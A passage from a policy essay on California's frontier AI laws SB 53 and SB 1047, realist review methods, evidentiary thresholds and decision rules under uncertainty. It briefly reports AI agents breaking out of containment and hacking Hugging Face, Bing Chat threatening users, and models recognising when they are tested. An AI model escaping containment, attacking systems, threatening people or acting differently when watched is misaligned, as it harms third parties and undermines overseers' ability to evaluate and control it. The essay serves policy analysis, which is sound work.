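The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk that, in a single incident, a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sets out the programme theory. Developers have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind those practices, while public bodies check the developers' claims. The law is also meant to produce evidence for later policies. The theory's four links resemble those in the hospital example, but the first differs in an important way.

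Under SB 53, each developer decides which capabilities to test for and how much risk is too much, whereas hospitals don't write their own report cards. The measurement link holds only if developers look for the right dangers and their tests reveal them. One part of this link has already failed. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Most of the law's definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or a catastrophe. Ziosi and co-authors want California to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents and to strengthen the system for evaluating models. It would be another sign of failure if outside testers regularly found dangerous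 capabilities that developers' own tests had missed.

The disclosure link holds if readers can use what developers publish to tell careful ones from careless ones. Publication alone is a poor test, because twelve companies had already published or updated frameworks in 2025, before the law took effect. The frameworks' wording is a better test, because SB 53 punishes developers for breaking their own frameworks but doesn't set how strict a framework must be. A developer's lawyers therefore have good reason to replace specific promises with vague ones. Ziosi and co-authors list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make. Researchers could count the promises in each framework that are specific enough to break, before and after January 2026. A steep fall would suggest that the law was making disclosure worse.

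Readers also won't see everything, because developers may redact trade secrets and security details, and the state will publish only anonymised summaries of incident reports, starting in 2027. Employees could fill some of the gaps, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility for protection. The law's strongest protections are for staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a danger may not qualify for them.

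The sanction link holds only if someone who reads the disclosures can punish a company for carelessness. A $1 million fine is small for a company that spends hundreds of millions training a model. Consumers could switch to another chatbot, but they have little reason to switch over a risk that falls mainly on strangers, such as a chatbot helping someone build a weapon. Companies and agencies that buy AI in bulk may have more influence, and shame could work through employees who don't want to be associated with a reckless firm.

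Legislators have kept acting since SB 53 passed. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that Newsom had signed new legislation on independent audits by mid-September 2026. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) also describes frontier AI laws in New York and Illinois. This fits the theory that disclosure leads to closer regulation, but legislators might have acted without any disclosures under SB 53. The link would clearly have failed if an outsider proved that a developer had broken its framework and neither officials nor buyers reacted.

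The response link requires developers to reduce the danger, not just improve their documents. Developers do sometimes act on test results. Three added safeguards against biological weapons, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But the safeguards came before the law took effect, and no public evidence ties OpenAI's decision to the law. If frameworks grew longer every year while models did no better on independent safety tests, developers would probably be improving only their documents.

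The three theories of how a disclosure policy can be defeated also apply here. Resistance began before the law existed, when industry lobbying weakened the bill, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). Press coverage could push developers to prevent the most embarrassing failures ahead of the most dangerous ones. Developers might also game the law by training a model to do well on the tests named in a framework, or by keeping a risky model for internal use, where outsiders see much less.

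A realist reviewer would turn all this into conditional findings:

- If outsiders can check a promise, expect developers to keep it more often. If only the developer can check it, expect improvements mainly in the wording.
- If a law punishes broken promises but sets no minimum standard, expect the promises to become vaguer.
- If developers need to report only incidents involving death, injury or enormous losses, expect the state to miss many of the incidents that could have warned it.
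- If a failure would mostly hurt a developer's own customers, expect market pressure to help. If it would mostly hurt other people, expect little to change without regulators.
- If the staff who notice a danger have no legal protection, expect the state to hear about it late or not at all.

The finding about incident thresholds has the best support, because the Hugging Face case is an actual example. The finding about vaguer promises is based on reasoning about incentives, and comparing old and new frameworks could easily prove it wrong.

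### Sound evidence in flawed studies

Most of the evidence on SB 53 comes from news reports, legal texts and companies' statements. Reviewers conventionally check the quality of each study and discard the weak ones before they start the analysis. Pawson thinks this wastes good evidence, because a study with an unreliable conclusion can still contain reliable findings.

Pawson's main example is a pair of evaluations of youth mentoring, in which adults befriend and advise young people in difficulty. One evaluator was enthusiastic about an American scheme for teenagers at risk, while the other was highly critical of a British scheme meant to make excluded young people employable. Pawson finds so many faults in the design and analysis of both evaluations that neither overall conclusion is reliable. But the evaluators also described in detail how particular mentors and young people got on, and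 Pawson argues that readers can still learn a lot from these details about when mentoring helps.

Flawed studies can also compensate for one another's weaknesses. Pawson and colleagues imagine reviewers who want to know whether patients use ratings to choose a hospital. The reviewers find a telephone survey in which people describe their own habits, a test of whether people understand the tables, admissions figures from before and after the ratings were published, a comparison between people who did and didn't receive the ratings, and interviews about real choices. If most people surveyed say they use the ratings but most people tested can't explain them, the reviewers should doubt the survey.

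This is convincing as long as the flaw in the study doesn't affect the detail the reviewer wants to use. A small sample barely weakens an account of why one mentoring relationship broke down. But an evaluator who wanted the scheme to succeed might have left that account out, and a reviewer with a favourite theory can find a supporting quotation in almost any long report. For SB 53, a news story is good evidence that the state considered the Hugging Face hack too minor to report, but very poor evidence about whether the law reduces harm.

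### Forecasting the effect of a smoking ban

Realist reviewers can study a policy that nobody has evaluated yet. Wong, Pawson and Owen (2011), in *Policy guidance on threats to legislative interventions in public health*, studied a proposed ban on smoking in cars carrying children when no such ban had been formally evaluated.

They began with public health laws in general and listed eight threats that could make one fail, such as misidentifying the problem, weak public support, lobbying and poor enforcement. They dropped three threats on which they found little evidence and merged two others, which left four to test against 99 studies. More than a third of those studies were one-off questionnaires, so much of the evidence was people's descriptions of their own views and habits.

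Smoking could raise the level of fine particles in a car up to a thousandfold, and opening windows helped but didn't remove the danger. Even among smokers, support for a ban averaged 59 percent. Wong and colleagues identified two likely mechanisms behind this support, a wish to protect children and regret at having started smoking. They expected little opposition from tobacco companies, which had publicly promised not to encourage young people to smoke.

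Since nobody had studied enforcement of these bans, the reviewers turned to laws on mobile phones and child seats in cars. In New York City, the share of drivers holding a phone fell from 2.3 to 1.1 percent after a ban but had returned to 2.1 percent a year later. In Washington, DC, it fell from 6.1 to 3.5 percent and was 4.0 percent a year later. The reviewers concluded that passing a law isn't enough, and that compliance lasts longer when police crackdowns and publicity make people expect to be caught. They forecast that a smoking ban would be enforceable with sustained effort, and that people might comply without enforcement where they care strongly about protecting children.

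England and Wales introduced a ban in 2015 and Scotland in 2016, which made it possible to check the forecast. *Smoke-free vehicles* (Laverty, Filippidis and colleagues, 2021) used yearly surveys of 13,986 children. After allowing for a decline that had already begun, the odds of a child being exposed to smoke in a car fell by 22 percent after the ban (95 percent confidence interval 4 to 37 percent). Police had prosecuted few people, so a change in what parents considered acceptable may explain much of the fall.

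This is fairly good support for the idea that the ban would enforce itself, but there are reasons for caution. The odds of exposure had been falling by about 14 percent a year before the ban and then levelled off. If the earlier decline had continued, exposure would have fallen just as far within about a year and a half. The effect was also clear only among girls, younger children and less deprived children. An earlier study estimated a 72 percent reduction, and another found no effect distinguishable from the existing trend.

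*Realist review of policy intervention studies aimed at reducing exposures* (Apollonio, Wolfe and Bero, 2016) examined 25 US studies that measured exposure to hazards such as lead paint and dirty air. The original studies did not explain how the policies produced their effects. Rules that removed a known source of pollution, such as requirements for cleaner truck engines, generally worked. Regular monitoring helped to show whether people were complying. Advice mostly failed. In one study, researchers encouraged families to test their well water, and 89 percent of the wells contaminated with coliform bacteria were still contaminated when tested again.

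These results suggest that information does little when recipients lack the means to act on it, which is a reason to worry about SB 53's sanction link. But 21 of the 25 studies were about regulation and only two were about education, and 14 compared conditions before and after a policy without a control group. Few described how people had reacted to the policy or what else was happening at the time. Apollonio and colleagues could therefore identify which kinds of policy were associated with lower exposure, but often had to guess at the mechanisms. Reviewers of AI policy will have the same problem if researchers record only whether developers published a framework.

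### Can a realist review be wrong?

Pawson and colleagues acknowledge that their method will not tell policymakers whether a policy works. That is acceptable for California's officials, who already have a law and mainly need advice on running it. But a legislator elsewhere who is deciding whether to copy SB 53 needs some idea of how much harm it prevents, which a list of the conditions under which a policy works doesn't provide.

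People can also mean different things by "works". Porter (2015), in *The uncritical realism of realist evaluation*, argues that realist evaluators should state their values openly, because otherwise they risk serving whatever goals a bureaucracy has. SB 53 could satisfy officials who want information and companies that want to look responsible, yet make no one safer. Reviewers should therefore specify at the start which outcome they care about, and for whom.

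A more serious worry is how much discretion reviewers have. They choose the theories, decide when to stop searching, and judge which parts of a study to trust. Pawson and colleagues admit that others can't reproduce a realist review as they could a conventional one. They also advise against publishing a fixed protocol in advance, because the question often changes as reviewers learn more. Working without one is a reasonable way to explore a subject, but it removes one of the main protections against wishful thinking.

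*RAMESES publication standards* (Wong, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2013) was a response to concerns about rigour. The team examined 35 published realist reviews and then consulted 37 experts, who agreed over three rounds on 19 items that every such review should report. Reviewers should explain how they searched, why they included or excluded evidence, how they analysed it and what they changed along the way. Readers can then follow the reasoning and object to particular steps. The standards don't ensure that two teams would reach the same conclusion. A government could test how much the findings depend on the reviewers by paying two teams to review the same law separately.

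Realists can also explain away almost any result by appealing to context. If a disclosure law fails in one state and succeeds in another, a reviewer can always find some difference between the states to explain it. The problem is worse when there are few cases. Six yes-or-no features of context can combine in 64 ways, but there are only about a dozen leading AI developers, so a reviewer who looks long enough will find some combination that fits the results. The smoking forecast had a milder version of this weakness. Wong, Pawson and Owen expected sustained enforcement to matter but allowed that the ban might enforce itself, so a success would have fit their forecast whether policing was strict or light.

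Trials can test some claims about context. Bonell et al. reject the realists' hostility to experiments but agree that evaluators should find out how, why and for whom a policy works. In a "realist trial", researchers state the mechanism in advance, measure its intermediate steps, and check whether the effect differs between settings as predicted. For example, a regulator could predict that outside checks of safety claims will change behaviour mainly at companies whose customers read the results, then randomly choose which companies must be checked.

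Such trials need many participants. Detecting a difference between the effects in two equal halves of a sample takes about four times as many participants as detecting an overall effect of the same size. Such a trial might be possible with thousands of companies that use AI, but not with a dozen frontier developers.

Pawson remains sceptical of trials of complex programmes. The main example in *Pragmatic trials and implementation science* (Pawson, 2019) is a trial of printed reminders in a newsletter for 15,000 healthcare providers in Ontario. The reminders were meant to get family doctors to refer more patients with diabetes for eye screening, but the researchers detected no effect. Pawson argues that such results apply only to the case studied, and that explaining them takes evidence from many cases and several methods. That may be true, but a health service about to pay for similar reminders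 would still want to know that these had failed. A review of plausible mechanisms might never have shown this, because it is easy to believe that a reminder helps a busy doctor.

For laws like SB 53, where a trial is impossible, the best protection is to make forecasts that could fail. Before anyone knows the outcome, reviewers would write down the context, the mechanism, the expected result and the result that would make them give up the theory. For instance, they might forecast that developers whose frameworks outsiders can check will, within a year, close most of the gaps those outsiders find, and that other developers will close far fewer. If both groups did equally well or badly, the reviewers would have to admit that outside checking mattered less than they thought, and could not rescue the theory by looking for another difference between the companies.

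## How much evidence to demand before acting

A year before California adopted SB 53, its legislators passed a more demanding AI safety bill, SB 1047. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test whether these models could cause catastrophic harm, for instance by helping someone create a new pathogen, and take reasonable steps to prevent it. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Almost everyone who argued over the bill wanted "evidence-based" AI policy, but they disagreed about how much evidence a government needs before it acts.

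### The dispute over SB 1047

Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, opposed the bill in a letter to its author, State Senator Scott Wiener (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Lofgren wrote that the science of AI safety was in its infancy, so the bill would hold developers to standards and tests that did not yet exist. She saw "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models, but ample evidence of misinformation and discrimination. She also expected developers to stop sharing models openly if they could be liable for what strangers did with them.

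Twelve days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the speaker of the state assembly that the bill would barely hinder anyone who wanted to build a biological weapon, because a model released in another state would still reach California over the internet. They thought controlling the physical tools that weapon-makers need would work better. This objection is stronger than the lack of evidence of danger, because it would hold even if the danger were certain.

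Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, replied that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves identified the danger, and that the bill mainly required tests the largest developers had already promised to run. He argued that a legislature that waits for completely clear standards will never pass a law. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called the bill the "bare minimum" and pointed out that it did not require licences.

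Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe. He mainly objected that the bill selected models by size and cost and ignored how people used them. A small, specialised model might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He did ask for rules based on "empirical evidence and science", but he meant evidence about which systems are dangerous and where AI is heading, not proof that AI had already caused a disaster.

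### From a high standard to faster evidence

Five days before the veto, seventeen researchers proposed in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet a high standard. They reasoned that major legislation can do more harm than good if nobody clearly understands the risks it addresses. Until the evidence met that standard, they wanted more transparency from developers, monitoring of harm after release, and a blueprint that would settle in advance which policy should follow if a particular capability or harm appeared.

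In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) made three complaints about the statement. Its milestones, such as "a taxonomy of risk vectors", were so vague that nobody could tell when researchers had reached them. Five of the seventeen signatories had ties to companies that AI rules might affect, and the statement did not disclose these ties. Most importantly, a high standard of evidence can block rules that would produce evidence. They accept that limited understanding can justify postponing rules on what developers may build or release, but not rules on what developers must document.

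The two camps were therefore closer than they sounded. Even Lofgren and Eshoo praised SB 1047's public reporting requirements and its protection for whistleblowers.

In July 2025 the same seventeen researchers and three others published a paper in *Science* (described in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, 2025). They asked how policy could speed up the production of evidence, so that a lack of good evidence would not paralyse governments, and no longer called for a high evidentiary standard. Their proposals included outside testing before release, more disclosure of how companies reduce risks, and legal protection for independent testers. They also acknowledged that people have used calls for evidence to stall regulation, and this time they listed their company ties.

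This concession covers much of what Casper and colleagues had argued, but it doesn't settle what a government should do about a costly rule, such as a ban on releasing certain models, while the evidence is still weak.

### The argument for waiting

The case for holding off on costly rules runs roughly like this:

1. Regulation can do harm.
2. The more harm a measure could do, the stronger the evidence for it should be.
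3. The evidence on AI risks, and on what reduces them, is weak.
4. Governments should therefore wait for better evidence before they adopt costly measures.

All three premises are reasonable. Rules may have helped coal replace nuclear power, and hardly anyone would demand as much proof for a reporting form as for a ban. But the conclusion follows only if waiting is neutral, the evidence will arrive in time, and that evidence is unbiased.

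Waiting for better evidence leaves decisions to others, including developers and courts. ARI, an advocacy group that wants federal AI rules, reports that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned, describes how engineers designed the early internet for a small community whose members trusted one another. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant to count the connected machines, and it disrupted 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. A court convicted the student, but the weaknesses remained, and they became much harder to remove once the internet was a commercial network.

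This is a single case, chosen with hindsight. Strict security rules in 1980 might have stifled the internet, and a bad law can be hard to undo. The example shows only that a decision to wait needs justification, as a decision to act does.

Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, points out that the most conclusive evidence of a catastrophic risk is the catastrophe itself, which nobody wants to see. Governments can use evidence that arrives earlier. The California report observes that people could predict that a nuclear weapon would do enormous damage without seeing one explode. But that prediction rested on well-tested physics, and nobody has a comparable theory of what advanced AI will do, so forecasts about AI deserve less confidence.

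Evidence of dangerous capabilities arrived fairly quickly after the veto. By mid-2025, according to the California report, an OpenAI model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, and Anthropic had put extra safeguards on a new model. In 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Lofgren's remark about "little scientific evidence" was therefore soon out of date as a description of what models can do, although none of this evidence shows that a model has caused mass casualties. Because nobody tried SB 1047, two years of waiting produced no evidence about whether it would have reduced harm.

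### Biases in the evidence on AI

The remaining assumption is that the available evidence gives a fair picture. Casper and colleagues list six reasons to doubt this:

- **Selective disclosure.** Companies choose what to publish. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, but Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong.
- **Ease of measurement.** Researchers can easily detect a model that insults an ethnic group. It is harder to detect one that describes the group's members in subtly worse terms.
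- **Precedent.** Harms that have already happened leave data, and unprecedented ones do not. A dam or an oil rig can work well for years before it fails.
- **Who does the research.** Most AI researchers come from a few countries and may overlook problems elsewhere, such as discrimination by caste in India.
- **What researchers value.** Birhane and colleagues analysed 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019 and found far more concern with performance than with ethics or users' rights.
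- **Who pays.** Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at a leading AI conference in 2023. Abdalla and Abdalla found that a large majority of the academic computer scientists they examined had worked for big technology companies or received money from them.

Most of these biases probably make AI look safer than it is, but some make it look more dangerous. Researchers who specialise in catastrophic risks look for dangers and may get more funding when they find them. A developer can also benefit if people think its model is frighteningly powerful. Nobody has measured the net effect, so although these biases are a reason to trust the evidence less, they do not show that the danger is large.

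### The comparison with tobacco and oil

Casper and colleagues also argue that industries have long used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They print three unattributed quotations, which are hard to tell apart, and invite readers to guess who said each one. In one, about tobacco, a cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 to take "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence." Another comes from a 1990 paper opposing action on climate change, and the third from a 2024 letter in which Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed SB 1047.

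Regulators have been slow to act on strong evidence of harm, and companies have cast doubt on dangers their own research had found. Researchers had strong evidence by the 1950s that smoking caused lung cancer, but US regulators did not require a warning on cigarette packs until 1966, and that warning said only that smoking "may be hazardous". According to the California report, tobacco companies' own research had confirmed the danger, while an executive wrote that "doubt is our product". ExxonMobil's scientists forecast global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, but the company publicly described such forecasts as speculative.

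Doubt is sometimes justified. In the 1990s, most published studies suggested that hormone therapy protected the heart, but people who doubted this were right to do so. A bad motive also does not make an argument wrong. If a tobacco company says that a study has no control group, readers can check the study to see whether that is true.

The guessing game is also weak evidence about motives. Honest and paid sceptics use the same phrases, so the phrases barely help to tell them apart. The famous cases are a biased sample, because historians have more reason to write about an industry when its doubts proved false.

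Tobacco and oil companies dishonestly contradicted in public what they knew in private. The California report explicitly does not claim that AI companies share their motives. Several AI developers have published alarming test results about their own models, which is the opposite of what the tobacco companies did, although nobody outside those developers knows what they have left out.

The comparison therefore suggests only that outsiders need access to companies' internal research and should discount claims they cannot check, such as a company's assurance that it has found no sign of danger. They have no reason to discount an argument whose premises anyone can examine. The undisclosed company ties behind the 2024 statement are a good reason to read it critically, but they do not refute its claim that costly policies need stronger evidence.

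S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who later broke with the company, wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". Green thought people should do whatever is reasonable in the circumstances. That is sensible but vague, and doctors put it more exactly.

### The threshold probability

In 1975 two physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, worked out how sure a doctor should be that a patient has a disease before treating it. Treatment helps a patient who has the disease but can only harm one who does not. The same reasoning applies to a government considering a rule.

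Let *p* be the probability that action is needed. Let *B* be the net benefit of acting when action is needed, and *H* the net harm of acting when it is not, both compared with doing nothing. Then:

expected gain from acting = *p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *H*

This is positive when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*. Rearranging gives the threshold probability:

act if *p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

Only the ratio of *H* to *B* matters, so nobody has to estimate either in dollars or lives. The policies in this table are examples, and people could reasonably assign them other ratios.

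| *H* : *B* | Threshold | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 9 | 10% | A duty to report serious AI incidents |
| 1 : 1 | 50% | A compulsory outside audit before each release |
| 4 : 1 | 80% | A licensing system that delays useful models by a year |

The formula supports the idea that measures with larger downsides need stronger evidence, since a larger *H* raises the threshold. But the threshold also depends on how much harm a policy could prevent. The 2024 statement leaves this out and links the standard of evidence to how committal the policy is. If a licensing system has an *H* of 4 and a *B* of 1, a government should be 80 percent sure before adopting it. If the same system would prevent a much worse disaster, raising *B* to 36, the threshold is only 10 percent.

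Someone who wants to be 95 percent sure that a measure is needed before acting is implicitly assuming that acting needlessly is 19 times as bad as failing to act when necessary. That may be true of some measures, but few people who ask for proof would defend the ratio if they saw it written down.

For a policy, "action is needed" has to mean both that the danger is real and that the measure would reduce it. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 40 percent chance that AI will soon be able to help terrorists build biological weapons and, if so, a 30 percent chance that SB 1047 would prevent this. Then *p*, the probability that action is needed, is 0.40 × 0.30, or 12 percent. That is enough for a measure with a threshold of 10 percent but not for one with a threshold of 50 percent. Even proof of the danger would raise *p* only to 30 percent. The objection that the bill would not work therefore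 deserved more attention than it got, and better evidence about governance tools can be worth more than better evidence about risks.

The formula also helps locate disagreements. Wiener thought SB 1047 would add little burden, since developers had already promised to do most of what it required, and might prevent a catastrophe. Lofgren thought it would damage open research and the state's economy and prevent almost nothing. They could have agreed on how dangerous AI was and still disagreed about the bill, so more research on the danger might not have settled their argument.

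The calculation has several weaknesses. *H* and *B* are usually guesses, so people can adjust them to get the answer they want. If someone makes *B* a thousand times as large as *H*, the threshold falls to about 0.1 percent and almost any measure passes. The formula also compares acting now with never acting, but a government can often wait and act once it knows more. And the formula is useless when nobody can defend even a rough probability.

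### How the cost of error affects science

No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that this decision should depend on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people should demand much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

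Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied that scientists need not accept or reject anything. They can report a probability and let other people decide what to do. Scientists would then not have to weigh the consequences. The threshold formula divides the work in roughly this way, with researchers supplying *p* and politicians supplying *H* and *B*.

Heather Douglas showed in 2000 that the division is hard to maintain, because scientists make uncertain choices long before they have a probability to report. For example, several pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers from a study of the pollutant dioxin and disagreed about how many of the rats had tumours. Counting more of the borderline slides as tumours makes a false alarm about dioxin more likely but reduces the chance of missing a real danger.

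People who test AI models have to decide how well a model must do on biology questions before they report that it could help a novice make a weapon. When Anthropic added safeguards because it couldn't rule out that they were needed, it accepted the risk of an unnecessary precaution to avoid missing a danger. Another developer could run the same tests, wait for clear proof of danger before adding safeguards, and truthfully report that it had found none.

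Officials who read that "there is no evidence" of a risk should ask what the testers would have counted as evidence and who chose the cut-off. The cut-off should be set before the tests. In Douglas's view, the consequences of a mistake can affect how much evidence scientists require, but they are never evidence that a claim is true or false.

### GRADE's five exceptions

Medicine has turned this reasoning into rules that committees can follow. Under GRADE, a panel makes a strong recommendation when it thinks almost all informed patients would choose the same option, and a weak or conditional one when a sizeable minority might not. Panels should rarely make strong recommendations on low or very low-quality evidence, but the fifteenth paper in the *GRADE Guidelines* series describes five situations in which they may.

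| Situation | Medical example | Strong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's life is in danger, and weak evidence suggests that a treatment helps | The antiviral drug oseltamivir for bird flu | For the treatment |
| The benefit is uncertain, but the harm or cost is well established | Head-to-toe scans to screen for cancer | Against |
| Weak evidence suggests that two options work equally well, and one is clearly less harmful | Antibiotics, in place of radiation or surgery, for an early stomach lymphoma linked to bacteria | For the less harmful option |
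| Strong evidence shows that two options work equally well, and weak evidence suggests that one is more harmful | ACE inhibitors, a type of blood-pressure drug, during pregnancy | Against the option that may be more harmful |
| The benefit is modest, and weak evidence suggests a catastrophic harm | Testosterone for men with prostate cancer | Against |

According to the paper, the panel would feel little regret about any of these if later evidence showed it had been wrong. In the threshold formula, *H* is small compared with *B*.

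The most important case for AI is a modest benefit that comes with a possible catastrophe. Good evidence shows that testosterone treatment improves quality of life, bones and muscles in men with symptoms of testosterone deficiency, while only weak evidence links it to prostate cancer. A panel of hormone specialists nevertheless strongly recommended against it for men who had prostate cancer or unexplained warning signs, such as a lump in the prostate. Following this advice meant missing a moderate improvement in their lives, but it may have spared some of them a deadly cancer.

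By the same reasoning, a government could strongly recommend against releasing an AI model if weak evidence suggested that it could help someone start a pandemic and the release would bring only modest benefits. The benefits could easily be modest if the model were slightly better than those already on sale, but that would be harder to argue if it were about to speed up the search for new medicines. The 2013 paper describes the benefits in this situation as modest, but MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, a newer version of the list, allows them to vary. Someone using the newer version would still have to weigh a large benefit against the possible harm.

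There also has to be some evidence of catastrophic harm, since acting on the bare possibility would rule out almost everything. The hormone specialists advised against testosterone only for men with a diagnosis or a warning sign, and an AI rule could be targeted in the same way. Transformer recommends "if-then commitments", under which a developer must have specified protections in place if tests show that its model has a particular dangerous capability. This approach imposes little burden if the danger never materialises, because no restriction applies until the warning sign appears. However, it works only if the tests detect the capability, and models increasingly recognise when somebody is testing them.

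### The exception that counts against regulation

Opponents of AI rules can use the same list. Head-to-toe scans might find some cancers early, but they definitely produce false alarms, which lead to anxiety, invasive tests and expense. GRADE therefore allows a strong recommendation against them. AI licensing could be similar, because it would certainly cost money and delay useful products, while nobody knows how much harm it would prevent.

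Which exception applies therefore depends on what counts as the intervention. If it is releasing a powerful model, weak evidence of catastrophe is a reason not to release it, whereas if it is regulation, weak evidence of benefit is a reason not to regulate. Doctors seldom have this problem, because leaving a patient untreated is the obvious default. In AI policy, both the company and the government propose to do something, and either can describe its own preference as the default. An analyst should assess both choices, not just the one they distrust.

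The exception for uncertain benefits also requires good evidence of the harm or cost, which critics of SB 1047 did not have. Lofgren warned that companies might leave California or withhold models from it, and cited Meta's decision not to release some of its models in Europe. Wiener replied that similar predictions about California's privacy law had proved false. One company's decision about a different law is weak evidence of how the industry would have reacted to SB 1047. With weak evidence on both sides, a panel following GRADE would probably have made only a conditional recommendation for or against the bill.

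Supporters of the bill could not have relied on the exception for life-threatening situations either. Bird flu patients are known to be gravely ill, and the only doubt is whether the treatment works. With AI, people also disagree about whether there is a grave danger to begin with.

The case where two options seem equally good may be more useful in everyday policymaking. If nobody can tell whether outside audits reduce harm more than publishing test results does, and publishing costs far less, a government could confidently recommend publishing.

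### How often panels keep to the exceptions

Exceptions like these are safe only if people do not apply them too broadly, and the record in medicine is mixed. *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence* (2014) examined 456 recommendations that the WHO graded between 2007 and 2012. Of the 289 strong ones, 160 (about 55 percent) rested on evidence of low or very low quality.

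Alexander, Brito and colleagues (2016), in *World Health Organization strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence*, then checked those 160 against the five situations. Only 25, or 16 percent, fitted. The panels had underrated the evidence for another 33, and 29 were statements of good practice that did not need a grade. The other 73, or 46 percent, should have been conditional. Excluding the misgraded recommendations and the good-practice statements, about a quarter were legitimate exceptions.

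Irish panels seem to have done better than the WHO's. In *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence*, Chong, Sharp and colleagues (2023) studied 151 strong recommendations from eight national guidelines. Of these, 96 rested on low or very low-quality evidence or on no studies. Among those 96, 78 had at least some evidence, and 55 of the 78 (71 percent) fitted one of the five situations, mostly the life-threatening one. Half of the guidelines dealt with emergencies, which explains part of the difference.

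However, none of the Irish guidelines mentioned the five situations. The researchers matched the recommendations to them afterwards, and it is usually possible to find some justification for a decision after it has been made. The 71 percent is therefore the share of recommendations that could be defended, and it doesn't measure how many panels had reasoned this way.

Alexander (2015) interviewed members of WHO panels about why they made strong recommendations on weak evidence. Some doubted that conditional recommendations were useful, some mentioned politics, and some were confident that the treatment worked, whatever the formal rating. Chong and colleagues note that countries adopt the WHO's strong recommendations more often than its conditional ones, so a panel that wants its advice adopted has a reason to overstate its case.

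*Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines* criticises leading US heart and cancer organisations for switching to expert "consensus" when good evidence is lacking. The label seems to let their panels make strong recommendations anyway. In the 1990s, panels recommended hormone therapy in terms that doctors took as strong. *GRADE Guidelines* suggests that a weak recommendation would have been appropriate, possibly even one against it.

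Expert panels on AI will feel the same pressures, probably more strongly, because ministers want clear advice and companies have billions of dollars at stake. A panel that strongly recommends or opposes an AI rule on weak evidence should name the exception it is relying on and give its evidence for each condition. For a rule against releasing a model, it would have to show why the benefits of release are modest, what suggests it could be catastrophic, and why the panel would have little to regret if the model turned out to be harmless.

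## Decision rules when probabilities cannot be trusted

The threshold probability is useful only if a government can roughly estimate how likely it is that action is needed. For many AI policies, careful experts would give very different estimates, and none could show that the others were wrong. Economists and planners have devised several decision rules for this situation. Some use no probabilities and others use a range of them, and the rules often lead to different policies.

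Since Frank Knight's work in 1921, economists have distinguished risk from uncertainty. Under risk, people know the probabilities, as a casino does at the roulette table. Under Knightian uncertainty, they know what could happen but have no sound basis for judging how likely each outcome is.

Deep uncertainty is usually defined more broadly than Knightian uncertainty. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems*, which draws on work by Robert Lempert, Warren Walker and others, defines it as a situation in which the parties to a decision do not know or cannot agree on how the system works, which outcomes matter most, or how probable the inputs are. Other writers treat the two terms as synonyms, including Dominitz and Manski (2025) in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*.

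Lofgren and Wiener's dispute over SB 1047 involved all three kinds of disagreement.

### A choice between three policies

Suppose a government can leave AI developers alone, require them to report serious incidents, or license them. The risk from AI may be mild or severe. If it is severe, licensing may work, or it may fail, for example because a developer abroad releases a dangerous model anyway. The payoffs below are invented. Zero is the best possible result, and each point below zero stands for the same amount of harm or cost.

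| Policy | Risk mild | Risk severe, licensing works | Risk severe, licensing fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | −100 | −100 |
| Reporting duty | −2 | −70 | −90 |
| Licensing | −20 | −30 | −120 |

Licensing loses 20 points even if AI is fairly safe, and if licensing fails, the country suffers the full harm as well as the burden of licensing. The reporting duty imposes little burden and helps somewhat in both severe cases.

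If the government trusted its probabilities, it could calculate each policy's expected value by multiplying the payoff in each state by the probability of that state and adding up the results. The probabilities in the first column are in the same order as the states above.

| Probabilities | No rule | Reporting duty | Licensing | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.025, 0.025 | −5.0 | −5.9 | −22.8 | No rule |
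| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | −10.0 | −9.8 | −25.5 | Reporting duty |
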